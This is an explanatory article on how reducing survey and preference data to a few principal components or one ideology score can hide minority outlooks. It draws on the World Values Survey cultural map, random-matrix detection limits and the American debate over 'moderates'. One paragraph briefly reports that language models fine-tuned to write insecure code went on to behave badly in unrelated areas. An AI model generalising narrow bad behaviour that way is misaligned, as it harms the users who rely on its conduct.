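# Variance explained is not moral weight: how minority worldviews are lost when value data are reduced to a few dimensions

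## How are people's values summarised in a few dimensions, and why?

Social scientists, pollsters and AI developers often need to describe what large numbers of people value. They commonly use dimension reduction, which replaces people's answers to many questions with each person's, or each country's, position on a few axes. "Left" and "right" in politics are an informal version of this. Statistical methods usually choose axes that account for as much as possible of the differences between people. An unusual outlook, meaning a joint pattern of answers across many questions that few people share, adds little to the total of those differences, so it can drop out of the summary without making the summary look any worse.

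### Value data

Value data form a table with one row per person and one column per question. The best-known public example is the World Values Survey, which has run rounds of national surveys since 1981 and often pools its data with the European Values Study. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* (2024), the joint file for 2017 to 2022 holds the answers of more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions. An eighth round began in January 2024 and, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page, is due to end in 2026.

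The questions come in mixed formats. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* reproduces the wording of several. One asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). Another asks whether abortion can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between, and a third how proud the respondent is of their nationality, with four possible answers. Three invented respondents might fill in the table like this:

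| | Importance of God (1–10) | Abortion justifiable (1 = never, 10 = always) | National pride (1 = very proud, 4 = not at all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Person B | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Person C | 10 | 9 | 2 |

A and B have the combinations most readers would expect. C is devout and also thinks abortion is justifiable, which is coherent but less common in most places.

Pairwise preference data are the other main type, and AI developers collect them in bulk. A person reads two chatbot responses to the same request and picks the better one. In the resulting table, each row is a person, each column is a comparison, and each entry records a choice. Most of the table is empty because each person sees only a small part of the comparisons. Developers often ignore who made each choice and pool them all to train a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the responses people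 chose. They then use those scores to train the AI system. These choices are a less direct sign of values than survey answers, because a person may prefer a response for its length or tone as easily as for its moral content.

### How principal component analysis works

The standard tool for finding the axes is principal component analysis (PCA). It treats each person as a point in a space with one dimension for each question. Two questions give an ordinary scatter plot, and the same geometry applies to two hundred questions, although the space can't be drawn.

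The analyst first centres the data, subtracting from each column its average, so that the average respondent sits at the origin. Usually the analyst also divides each column by its standard deviation, since otherwise a question with a ten-point scale would count for more than one with a four-point scale merely because its numbers spread wider. Then comes a search for the direction along which the points spread out most:

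**v₁ = the direction v, of length 1, that maximises (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ · v)²**

Here n is the number of people, xᵢ is person i's row of centred answers, and xᵢ · v is that person's position, or score, along the direction v. Because the data are centred, the average squared score is the variance along v. The direction that maximises this variance is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as questions. Keeping all of them loses no information, because the centred answers can be recovered exactly from the scores.

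Information is lost through truncation, which means keeping the first few components and discarding the rest. The variance explained is the share of the total variation that the retained axes reproduce. A question's loading on an axis measures how closely the two are related. When the columns are standardised, it is usually reported as the correlation between answers to the question and scores on the axis. Each person's reconstruction error is the squared distance between their actual answers and the answers rebuilt from the retained axes alone.

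For example, answers to two of the questions above, on God and on abortion, can be coded so that higher numbers are more traditional, and then standardised. If their correlation is 0.6, the first axis runs from secular on both questions to traditional on both and accounts for 80 percent of the variance. The second axis separates people whose two answers pull in opposite directions and accounts for the other 20 percent. If only the first axis is kept, someone one standard deviation above average on both questions is reconstructed exactly. Someone like person C, one standard deviation above average on religion and one below on abortion, scores zero on that axis. Although the axis explains 80 percent of the variance, C is reconstructed as average on both questions, so C's two strong views are lost and the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2.

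PCA succeeds by its own standard here, since for any given number of axes, no other linear axes give a smaller reconstruction error summed over everybody. But how much a small group can add to that sum depends on its size as well as on how far its members stand from the rest.

### The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map

The most famous such summary is the cultural map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from the World Values Survey. It places whole countries on two axes. The first runs from traditional values (religion, national pride, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, trust and participation. The World Values Survey's announcement *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) claims that, many nuances aside, human belief systems "boil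 down to these two major dimensions of cross-cultural variation".

That confidence rests on the often-repeated figure that the two axes explain more than 70 percent of the cross-national variance in ten indicators. Inglehart and Welzel give the details in the second chapter of *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). They averaged the answers to each of ten questions in each national survey, about 200 surveys in all, and ran a factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, on the averages. They then applied a varimax rotation, which turns the two axes within their shared plane so that each question loads mainly on one of them. This makes the axes easier to name without changing the total variance they explain. The first axis explained 46 percent of the variance and the second 25 percent, for a total of 71 percent. They also analysed the same ten questions using individual respondents'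 answers, but people quote that result much less often.

| Question (traditional or survival answer) | Axis | Loading, country averages | Loading, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| God is very important | Traditional | .91 | .70 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith over independence and determination | Traditional | .88 | .61 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | Traditional | .82 | .61 |
| Strong national pride | Traditional | .81 | .60 |
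| More respect for authority | Traditional | .73 | .51 |
| Security before self-expression | Survival | .87 | .59 |
| Not very happy | Survival | .81 | .59 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | Survival | .77 | .58 |
| Would not sign a petition | Survival | .74 | .54 |
| One must be careful about trusting people | Survival | .46 | .44 |

Among individuals, the first axis explained 26 percent of the variation and the second 13 percent. Together, the two axes therefore explain 39 percent of the differences between people, compared with 71 percent of the differences between countries on the same questions. They also capture some questions better than others. A question's squared loading is the share of its variance that its axis explains. For the importance of God, that share is about 83 percent between countries and 49 percent between individuals. For trust, it is about a fifth at both levels,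 so the map poorly represents anyone whose outlook depends on whom to trust.

Inglehart and Welzel attribute the lower loadings to measurement error, since people misread questions or answer carelessly, and much of this error cancels out in a national average. That is surely part of the explanation, but averaging cancels real disagreement just as well. A country split between fervent and indifferent people can have the same mean as a country of lukewarm believers. The drop from 71 to 39 does not show how much is noise and how much is real disagreement within countries.

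In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2010) grant that individual Italians "can fall anywhere on the map" and that national means give only partial information. They defend using the means on the ground that, on the map's two axes, countries differ from each other far more than the typical person differs from their own country's average. That may justify comparing countries, but it doesn't show how well two axes describe the variety of values within one country.

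The 71 percent also depends on the choice of questions. From the hundreds of items in the Values Surveys, an earlier analysis by Inglehart had used 22. The pair cut these to ten, keeping questions that tapped the two dimensions and that every round had asked in the same format, because a country with one answer missing would have dropped out entirely. The 71 percent is therefore a share of the variance in ten questions picked partly because they line up with the two axes. On a wider set the share is lower: Inglehart and Welzel (2005) report in *Exploring the Unknown* that two dimensions covered "over half" of the cross-national variance in more than twenty variables. They add that five questions about religion would have given an even tighter cluster, but that they deliberately chose a broader spread. Country scores from the ten questions correlate at .95 and .96 with scores from the longer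 list, so the axes themselves do not seem to be an accident of the selection.

Inglehart and Welzel wanted to test whether economic development goes together with changes in a society's values, and country averages on two broad axes are a reasonable way to do that. But it would be wrong to read the 71 percent as the share of human values that fits into two numbers.

### Why anyone would want so few dimensions

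The simplest reason to summarise values in a few dimensions is that people can read a chart with two axes but can't keep hundreds of columns of data in mind. Claims about those dimensions can also be checked. Before the 2005–2006 round of surveys, Inglehart and Welzel published predicted map positions for some 120 countries, almost half of which they had never surveyed. They based the predictions on national income, the make-up of the workforce, years under communist rule and a factor for cultural heritage. Inglehart and Welzel say this model had explained 82 percent of the variance in countries' positions in the first three rounds. Social scientists seldom risk publishing such predictions in advance, and it would have been hard to do so for each survey question separately.

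Another reason to keep only a few dimensions is that doing so reduces noise. Random errors in the answers to different questions are uncorrelated, so they spread across all the directions in the data, while attitudes that many people share are concentrated along a few. Dropping the small components therefore removes much of the error. The country-level data behind the map support this, because the two dimensions were more stable than the questions they combine. Between successive rounds of the survey, Inglehart and Welzel found correlations of .92 and .95 for the dimensions, against an average of .88 for the ten individual questions. But PCA does not show whether a component is small because it reflects careless answering or because it reflects a disagreement that involves only a few people.

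The third reason comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, where the worry is less about reading values than about learning them at all. The relevant technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what someone does and works out what reward they must be pursuing. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved a bound in 2004 for the case where the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the situation. To do almost as well as the expert, it is enough to observe m demonstrations, where

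**m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)**

and ε is the shortfall one will tolerate, γ the discount on future reward, and δ the accepted chance of failure. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, a thousand features call for about 21 billion demonstrations and ten features for about 120 million, a saving of nearly 180 times. Some people in the alignment field conclude that human values had better be low-dimensional, and suspect that they are, because the brain may steer behaviour through a small number of channels. On this view the notorious inconsistency of human values is almost good news, as it is what one would expect from squeezing a lot through a narrow opening.

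The argument is right that fewer unknowns need less data, but its numbers are less reliable. The bound gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and a cleverer method might need far fewer, so the figure of 21 billion does not prove that complex values are unlearnable. The theorem also assumes the k features are known, but finding the right ten is a large part of the problem. Finally, it covers only one expert with one reward. Even if each person's values could be reduced to ten dimensions, those ten might not be the same for everyone, as a summary of a whole population requires.

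One guess is that a PCA of people's judgements of how good various possible actions are would need fewer than about ten factors to capture most of the variance. Nobody has run that analysis, and the support offered for the guess is indirect. Language models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, have gone on to behave badly in unrelated areas, and one direction, or a handful, in a model's internal activity often controls the change. This is offered as support because it looks like a single axis of good and evil.

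Critics of the low-dimensional view reply that such a direction points to a concept but does not contain it. A model probably has a direction for "elephant" too, but one number could not explain elephants to someone who had never heard of them. The number is meaningful only in combination with what the rest of the network has learned about elephants. Defenders accept this but answer that the rest of the network is also finite, since a model that fits in eight gigabytes has a passable grasp of goodness and of many other things. Eight gigabytes is still far more than ten numbers. The finding shows that a model can rank actions along one line, but it leaves open how much the model had to learn about people to do so.

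These are good reasons to compress, and some of what compression discards is worth losing. But truncation discards the directions with the least variance, and variance measures how much people differ along a direction, not how much that direction ought to count.

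## When does a small group's outlook disappear from the leading components?

A small group's outlook survives truncation only if the group adds enough variance, and its size usually matters more for that than people expect.

### How much variance a group adds

Suppose a share p of the people in a survey hold a different outlook from the rest. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' average answers, with one entry for each question. Its squared length, ‖δ‖², is the sum of the squares of those entries.

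The group pulls the overall average towards itself, but only by pδ. After centring, its average member therefore sits at (1 − p)δ and the average non-member at −pδ. The variance this adds along δ is the average squared distance from the centre:

**p · (1 − p)²‖δ‖² + (1 − p) · p²‖δ‖² = p(1 − p)‖δ‖²**

The same formula can also be derived by comparing pairs of people. PCA computes its components from the covariance matrix, which Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) write as an average over all pairs in the data in *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering*. Two people from the same group differ only by individual variation, so their pair carries no information about the distance between the groups. Half of all pairs include one person from each group when the groups are equal in size, but fewer than 2 percent do when one group is 1 percent of the sample.

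| Group's share of the sample | p(1 − p) | Pairs that straddle the two groups | Distance needed to add as much variance as a 50% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 1 × |
| 10% | 0.09 | 18% | 1.7 × |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 2% | 5.0 × |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.2% | 15.8 × |

Biologists meet the same problem when they sort cells by which genes are active. DeMeo and Berger (2023), in *SCA*, simulated 1,000 cells measured on 1,000 genes, including 34 cells of a rare type that differed on ten genes. After PCA, the cluster that best matched the rare type had an F1 score of 0.153, where 1 is perfect. Their own method, which gives more weight to gene activity that is unusual for the data as a whole, scored 0.971. In a wider set of simulations, a rare type of 100 cells had to differ on about eleven genes, on average, before they could recover it with PCA. DeMeo and Berger were promoting a rival to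 PCA and chose cases that suit their method, so the gap between the scores may not carry over to other data. Still, a low score for PCA is expected when a group is both small and only slightly different.

### Ten people in a thousand

Suppose a survey puts 100 questions to 1,000 people. Answers to each question include noise with variance σ², independent across questions, which comes from both carelessness and personal quirks. People also disagree along two major axes, a religious one that adds 10σ² of variance and an economic one that adds 5σ².

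Ten of the respondents share another outlook. On every question their average answer lies σ above or below everyone else's, in a pattern perpendicular to both axes, so on average the ten are no more devout or secular, and no further left or right, than the other 990. Since they differ by σ on each of 100 questions, ‖δ‖² is 100σ², and they add 0.01 × 0.99 × 100σ² = 0.99σ² of variance along their own axis. The total variance is 115.99σ² (100σ² of noise, 10σ² and 5σ² from the two axes, and the ten's 0.99σ²), so the ten contribute about 0.85 percent of it.

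| Direction | Variance, including noise | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Religious axis | 11σ² | 9.5% |
| Economic axis | 6σ² | 5.2% |
| The ten people's axis | 1.99σ² | 1.7% |
| Each of the other 97 directions | σ² | 0.9% |

An analyst who keeps two components keeps the religious and economic axes. For an ordinary respondent, the expected reconstruction error is then 98σ², the noise in the 98 discarded directions. The ten people have that error plus their squared distance from the centre along the lost axis, 0.99² × 100σ² = 98σ². Their total is about 196σ², twice everyone else's, but this raises the average over all 1,000 people by only 1 percent. On the two-axis chart, the ten scatter around the centre just as the other 990 do.

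Dropping the axis that separates the ten people from the other 990 can be defended if the analyst wants to recover people's underlying views rather than reproduce the noise in their answers. Summed over everyone, keeping the axis recovers 990σ² of real difference but adds σ² of noise for each of the 1,000 people, or 1,000σ² altogether, so the total error is slightly smaller without it. However, keeping the axis improves the description of each of the ten by about 97σ² and worsens the description of each of the other 990 by only about 1σ². Dropping it is therefore the better choice only if the analyst is willing to add up gains and losses across different people.

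### When the group cannot be seen at all

These calculations assume the axes are known, but an analyst has to estimate them from the sample. This is difficult because PCA picks the direction in which the sample happens to vary most, so it finds directions of high variance even in pure noise. With 1,000 people and 100 questions, the largest component of pure noise has a sample variance of about (1 + √0.1)²σ² = 1.73σ², although the true variance is σ² in every direction.

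Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out how strong a real pattern must be to stand out from this. (An eigenvalue is the variance along a component.) With d questions and n people, the variance that the pattern adds must exceed

**σ²√(d/n)**

which in the example is 0.316σ². The ten people add 0.99σ², comfortably more. By the formula that Baik and colleagues give for patterns above the limit, their component should show up in the sample with a variance of about 2.19σ², clear of the noise at 1.73σ².

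If the ten people differ from the rest by only σ/2 on each question, half the previous distance, the variance they add falls to a quarter, about 0.25σ², which is below the limit. No component separates from the noise any more, and keeping extra components won't reliably recover the group. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, found that the directions of the components, as well as their variances, change abruptly at such a limit. *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* says that below it "nothing can be estimated". *Sparse PCA* (2024) explains that the leading direction found in a sample below the limit is, in large data sets, close to perpendicular to the true one.

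An outlook can therefore be missing from a summary because the analyst dropped its component or because the survey was too small to detect it. At their original distance, the ten people have a component in the results, and the analyst can choose to keep it. At half that distance, the group can't be detected at this sample size, but a larger survey would help. If the group's share stayed at 1 percent, it would reach the detection limit with about 1,630 respondents, including roughly sixteen members. For small groups, the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the group's share, so a group half as common needs a survey four times as large.

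*Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (Patterson, Price and Reich, 2006) describes the same limit for human populations. For a data set of a given size, two populations whose genetic divergence is below a threshold are "essentially undetectable" as separate groups, but slightly more divergence makes them easy to detect. Geneticists use this threshold to predict how much data a study will need.

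The joint file of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study has 156,000 respondents, an average of about 1,700 per country or region. On 100 questions, a 1 percent group at the halved distance would barely clear the limit in a national sample of average size. In the pooled file, the limit would be about 0.025σ², and the same group would exceed it tenfold. Truncating to the first few components could still remove the group, because a larger sample does not increase the group's share of the variance.

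These numbers depend on the theorem's assumptions. Baik and colleagues assume independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, at least as many samples as variables, and equal variance in all but a fixed number of directions. Their result describes the limit as samples and variables grow together, so with 1,000 people the cutoff is gradual. They proved the result for complex-valued data and only conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data. Paul's analysis covers the real-valued case.

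Survey answers are whole numbers on short scales, some questions are noisier than others, and the errors can be correlated. The short scales may matter least. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, note that the Gaussian theory has worked very well on genetic data that take only the values 0, 1 and 2. Correlated errors are more troublesome. If some respondents tend to agree with any statement the interviewer reads out, that habit produces its own axis, which can be far above the limit without reflecting any outlook.

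The limit also applies to PCA but not to every method. The developers of SMARTPCA, a program for genetic PCA, conjectured that no method could beat it. *Genetic Classification of Populations Using Supervised Learning* interprets this as a claim about methods that don't use group labels. There seem to be exceptions even without labels. According to *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016), data with many clusters can contain enough information to tell the clusters apart below PCA's limit, although the paper conjectures that finding them would take an impractical amount of computation.

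*Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems* (2015) covers data with two clusters and more variables (d) than people (n). For the clusters to be found, the squared size of the difference between them, in units of the noise, must reach roughly √(d/n) if the difference is spread over many variables, but only √(s/n) if it is confined to a small number s of them. So a minority that differs sharply on four questions may be easier to find than one with the same total difference spread over a hundred, provided the analyst uses a method that looks for concentrated differences.

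Knowing who belongs to the group helps far more. Suppose the ten people at half distance had named the same small religious movement elsewhere in the questionnaire. The researcher could then compare their average answers with everyone else's. If the ten were no different from the rest, the squared distance between the averages would be about 10σ² by chance, give or take 1.4σ². With the real difference it would be about 35σ², far too large to attribute to chance, even though PCA on the full table could not detect the difference.

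### Which small groups keep their place

A small group's outlook can survive truncation without adding a component of its own. Suppose the ten people differed from the rest only in being far more devout, by the same total distance of 10σ. Their whole difference would lie along the religious axis, so the two-axis chart would show them about three standard deviations from the centre, and their reconstruction error would be no larger than anyone else's. Truncation removes only the part of δ perpendicular to the retained axes, so extremists on a retained axis are fairly safe. The outlooks most at risk are those that cut across the majority's disagreements, like that of the devout person C who thinks abortion justifiable.

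A small group can take over a component if its answers are extreme enough. The ten people would have to differ from the rest by about 2.25σ on each question to overtake the economic axis, and by about 3.2σ to overtake the religious axis. One person alone would have to differ by 10σ on every question to overtake the religious axis. Bounded answer scales make such distances hard to reach. On a scale from 1 to 10, if the majority average 5.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of two points, nobody can be more than 2.25σ from the majority's average. To overtake even the economic axis, the ten would have to give the most extreme answer available a hundred times. People who do that may well be ticking boxes to finish the form quickly, so a component that a handful of respondents dominate needs checking before anyone treats it as an outlook.

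More generally, a component's rank is a poor guide to whether it separates groups. Chang (1983) proved in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture* that, when data mix two normally distributed groups, components with larger variance do not necessarily contain more of the distance between the groups. In one of his simulated data sets, that distance was concentrated in the components with the largest and the smallest variance, so keeping only the top few would have discarded part of what separated the groups.

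Chang also showed that rescaling the variables moves this information from one component to another. Standardising the columns is one such rescaling, and it can greatly help a minority. Suppose the survey adds six yes-or-no questions to which only the ten people answer yes. Before standardising, each question has a variance of 0.0099 and hardly affects the components. After standardising, each has a variance of 1, all of it due to the ten. Because the answers to the six questions are perfectly correlated, they give the group an axis with a variance of at least 6, more than the economic axis has on the standardised scale.

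Rescaling can just as easily hide a small group. *Model-based dimensionality reduction for single-cell RNA-seq using generalized bilinear models* describes a simulation with two common and two rare cell types that differ on only two of 1,000 genes. After two of the usual normalisation methods, the first two components separated the common types from each other but left both rare types mixed in with one of the common types. After two other methods, the components separated none of the types. The normalisation had shrunk the variance of the two informative genes and magnified the noise in the other 998.

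The choice of questions has a similar effect. Each added question on which the ten people differ from everyone else by σ adds 0.0099σ² of variance along their axis, and each added question about religion strengthens the religious axis. The order of the components therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers choose, as it did when Inglehart and Welzel cut their list to ten items.

The way the survey recruits people also affects whether a group's outlook appears in the leading components. The p in the formula is the group's share of the sample, which may differ from its share of the population. If the researchers deliberately recruited 100 members of the group among their 1,000 respondents, its axis would add 9σ² and overtake the economic one, although nobody's views had changed. The geneticist Gil McVean warned that uneven samples can distort the leading components, and recommended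 taking equal numbers from each population. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, a polemical critique, responds that equal numbers would fix PCA only in simplified simulations, because real populations also differ unequally from one another. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't change how a group's share of the sample affects the variance its axis adds.

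### How many components to keep

Analysts usually choose the number of components by a general rule rather than by looking for minorities, and whether the ten people's outlook is kept depends on the rule. To compare the rules, we can assume that all three patterns in the example spread evenly over the questions, so that every question has a variance of about 1.16σ². In a sample of 1,000, the first three components should then have variances of about 11.1σ², 6.1σ² and 2.2σ², followed by 97 noise components whose variances fall from 1.7σ² to 0.5σ².

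The scree plot, the oldest visual method, shows the components' variances in descending order. The analyst looks for the drop that separates the large values from the small ones. In the example, the obvious drop comes after 6.1σ², and the ten people's component looks like the largest of the small values. A careful reader might notice that it stands slightly apart from the rest, but the method is subjective and most people would probably keep only two components.

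Another common rule is to standardise the data and keep every component with an eigenvalue above one, on the reasoning that a component should account for at least as much variance as a single question. This rule keeps the ten people's component, which has an eigenvalue of about 1.9. But it also keeps roughly 31 components of pure noise, because about a third of the noise components exceed one by chance, so passing the rule does not distinguish a minority's outlook from noise.

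Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, corrects for chance. In the popular modern version, the analyst shuffles each column of the table separately, which breaks every connection between questions but leaves each question's variance unchanged. A component counts as real if it is larger than its counterpart in the shuffled data. In the example, the largest shuffled component has a variance of about 2.0σ², so the ten people's component, at 2.2σ², just passes and the analyst keeps exactly three components. Dobriban and Owen cite several comparisons in which parallel analysis was the most accurate rule and usually erred by keeping too many components.

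But parallel analysis can miss a minority when other axes are large. Shuffling leaves the variance from those axes in the columns, where it counts as noise. If the majority became more divided over religion, so that the religious axis added 40σ² instead of 10σ², the largest shuffled component would rise to about 2.5σ². The ten people's component would then fail the test, even though their views had not changed. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing, and they note that many real data sets have one giant factor, such as overall ability in educational tests.

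How strong a signal must be to shadow a weaker one depends on the data. In the simulations of *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), shadowing occurred only when the stronger signal was more than four times as strong as the weaker one. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals.

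| Rule | Components kept in the example | The ten people's axis |
|---|---|---|
| Scree plot | Probably 2 | Dropped |
| Eigenvalue above one | About 34 | Kept, along with about 31 noise components |
| Parallel analysis | 3 | Kept |
| Parallel analysis, with a religious axis of 40σ² | 2 | Dropped |

Dobriban and Owen propose using deflation to keep strong components from hiding weaker ones. The analyst subtracts each accepted component from the data and recalculates the threshold before testing the next. In the example, removing the two majority axes lowers the threshold to about 1.7σ², and the ten people's component exceeds it however strong the religious axis was. But each subtraction also makes it easier for the next component to pass, so the procedure can end up accepting too many.

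Their stricter version therefore keeps a component only if the sample shows its direction accurately enough that keeping it reduces the error in estimating everyone's underlying position. In the example, a component would need a sample variance of about 2.5σ² to meet that standard, so the ten people's axis would be dropped. This is the earlier argument about total error, with a slightly stricter standard because the analyst has to estimate the axis.

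Rules for choosing how many components to keep can give very different results on real data. Dobriban and Owen applied four of them to genetic data on 1,043 people from 51 populations. Parallel analysis kept 212 components, and a version without the random shuffling kept 122. Deflation kept all 1,042 components in the data, while a stricter version of it kept four. Nobody knows the right number, but when Dobriban and Owen plotted the components, they saw clear clusters in at least the first eight, including four that the strictest rule had discarded.

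## Do opinion surveys show real people being misread this way?

Surveys in the United States do show this. Political scientists have documented the problem best there, though they disagree about how many people it affects. American surveys often ask each respondent dozens of policy questions, and researchers then reduce that person's answers to one score from liberal to conservative. Many use item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing that treats ideology as one hidden quantity behind all the answers, much as it treats ability on an exam. IRT differs mathematically from PCA, but keeping one IRT score per person discards the same kind of information as keeping one principal component.

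The dispute is about people whose scores fall in the middle. Someone can get such a score by wanting moderate policies, or by holding strongly liberal views on some issues and strongly conservative views on others. A voter with this mix of views is in the same position as person C, who is devout but thinks abortion is justifiable.

### What a middling score measures

Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that ideology scores measure how consistently a person takes the liberal or the conservative side, and reveal little about what the person wants on any particular issue. He imagines a legislator with fairly moderate conservative positions in two policy areas, and a voter with an extreme liberal position in one and an extreme conservative position in the other. On an index built from one yes-or-no question in each area, the legislator gets the most conservative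 score possible and the voter scores exactly in the centre.

The same arithmetic can make a faithful representative look out of touch. Suppose a district has five voters, and each takes the liberal side on a different set of three out of five issues, arranged so that every issue has a liberal majority of three to two. A representative who always follows the majority votes liberal on all five issues, and so scores further left than every voter in the district. Similar scores can also hide disagreement. Broockman describes a libertarian legislator whose district is mostly Latino. The legislator and the typical constituent get similar scores because both hold a mix of liberal and conservative views, but the legislator tends to be liberal on the issues where the constituent is conservative, and vice versa.

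To see whether real voters are like this, Broockman ran two national surveys that offered seven concrete policies, numbered 1 to 7, on each of twelve issues. Points 3 and 5 matched the typical positions of Democratic and Republican politicians, and point 4 lay between them. Points 1, 2, 6 and 7 were more extreme than most politicians in either party would support. Most people's answers averaged close to 4 across the issues. But on the typical issue, about 45 percent of people chose one of the four outer positions and only 18 percent chose the middle one.

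Broockman also gave respondents an IRT score based on 21 separate yes-or-no questions and compared it with the number of outer positions they had chosen on the seven-point scales. People with scores near the centre chose at least as many outer positions as people at the two ends, so a middling score did not indicate moderate views.

The 45 percent figure depends on which positions count as outer ones, and Broockman's team wrote the policies. He says the surveys were meant to show how the two ways of summarising differ, and that future work should make stronger claims about the exact spread of opinion. Some people with middling scores may also have given extreme answers because they were not paying attention.

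### Three types of respondent

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, tried to separate the people who share the middle of the scale. They used a mixture model, which assumes that respondents come from several types and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each. The types differ in how they answer a yes-or-no question j:

| Type | Probability that person i answers yes | Who it is meant to describe |
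|---|---|---|
| Downsian | Λ(βⱼ(xᵢ − αⱼ)) | People whose answers follow from one position xᵢ on the liberal–conservative axis |
| Conversian | λⱼ | People with genuine views that the axis does not organise |
| Inattentive | ½ | People who answer as if at random |

The names come from Anthony Downs, who described voters choosing along a single dimension, and Philip Converse, who doubted that most people have an ideology. Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For each question, αⱼ is the point on the axis where Downsians split evenly, and βⱼ measures how sharply their answers change around that point.

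Three questions are enough to show how a pattern of answers can reveal a type of respondent. If the questions are ordered so that the conservative answer becomes more popular from one to the next, a centrist on the axis might answer liberal, liberal, conservative, accepting only the most popular conservative position. Someone who answers conservative, liberal, liberal has accepted the least popular conservative position and rejected the two more popular ones, which a single axis can explain only as a mistake. Fowler and colleagues found that they needed at least 20 questions per person because anyone can make a mistake.

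They applied the model to 285,485 respondents, nearly all from the 2012 to 2018 rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. It classed 72.8 percent as Downsian, 20.7 percent as Conversian and 6.5 percent as inattentive. They conclude that a single dimension accurately describes the policy views of most Americans, but not all.

Those percentages cover everyone, including the consistent liberals and conservatives whom the axis clearly describes. Among people with scores near the average, the probability of being Downsian was usually only a little above one half, and the probability of being Conversian was a little below it. So even if the model is right, a score near the middle is weak evidence that someone is a centrist.

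The Conversians also had a recognisable outlook, at least on some questions. These are the percentages of each group who gave the conservative answer in 2016 to 2018:

| Conservative answer | Conservative Downsians | Moderate Downsians | Liberal Downsians | Conversians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use Medicaid to pay for abortion | 92 | 53 | 11 | 93 |
| Make abortions illegal | 27 | 7 | 2 | 35 |
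| Oppose environmental enforcement | 94 | 43 | 3 | 26 |
| Oppose a higher minimum wage | 74 | 20 | 4 | 19 |

On abortion the Conversians were at least as conservative as the conservatives, but on the environment they were to the left of the moderates. Fowler and colleagues suggest that many of them may be liberal on economic policy and conservative on social policy. Conversians make up a fifth of the sample, far more than the 1 percent group in the earlier example, yet a one-axis summary would still put many of them in the centre.

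Fowler and colleagues checked the model partly with a 2010 survey in which 770 people answered questions about both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 an hour. Downsians with middling scores were much more likely than the other groups to reject both, as real centrists would. On questions the model had not used, moderate Downsians were also less likely than liberals or conservatives to take positions that fewer than 35 percent of respondents shared. Inattentive respondents took such positions most often, and Fowler and colleagues think this might explain why Broockman found so many extreme answers among people with middling scores.

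### A line and a point

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, a reply with the same title as the article it criticises, object to how the model classifies people as Downsian. Each respondent can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per question. The Downsian category is a line through that space. The Conversian category is a single point, because all Conversians share one set of probabilities λⱼ, and the inattentive category is another point. In effect, the model assigns each person to the nearest of the three. A line passes close to many more people than a point does, so most people who fit no category well are classified as Downsians.

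This matters because people can depart from the axis in opposite directions. Converse thought that attitudes towards social groups organise many people's views. Voters who sympathise with Black Americans and voters who are hostile to them take opposite sides on a set of issues. Both groups have genuine views that a liberal–conservative axis may describe badly, but they can't both be represented by the same Conversian point.

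Broockman and Lauderdale illustrate this with 2,500 simulated voters who have separate views on two areas, such as social and economic policy. Voters who are liberal in one area and conservative in the other fall in two opposite corners of the chart. The model put its Conversian point in one corner and classified the people in the other as Downsians, counting them as moderates because they were closest to the middle of the line. Broockman and Lauderdale found much the same pattern in the real surveys, where the Conversians leaned conservative in some years and liberal in others. The model seems to classify whichever off-axis group fits best that year as Conversian and leave the rest on the axis.

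In their main simulation, Broockman and Lauderdale created three groups of 5,000 simulated people who answered 75 questions on 15 issues. One group's views came entirely from ideology, and another's came half from ideology. In the third group, people's views on one issue were unrelated to their views on any other. The model classified about three-quarters of this third group as Downsians. It also labelled about twice as many of them moderate as in either other group, although all three groups had the same share of moderate opinions.

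In a further test, which is harder to dismiss, they simulated data with the same correlations between questions as the real surveys, but generated every respondent's answers by one common process, so there were no distinct types to find. The model still classified about the same proportion of simulated respondents as Downsian as in the real data. The 72.8 percent therefore can't be read as the share of people whose views one axis describes well.

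Fowler and colleagues reported that their method recovered the correct shares in simulations, but according to Broockman and Lauderdale, the model itself had generated the simulated data. The two sides also disagree about what it means that the share of Conversians falls when the Downsians get a second axis. Fowler and colleagues take the fall as a sign that public opinion has more structure than their count of Conversians implies. Broockman and Lauderdale answer that a plane passes close to even more people than a line does. Both points seem right. A second axis does describe more people, but comparing it with a single point is a poor way to measure how well it describes them.

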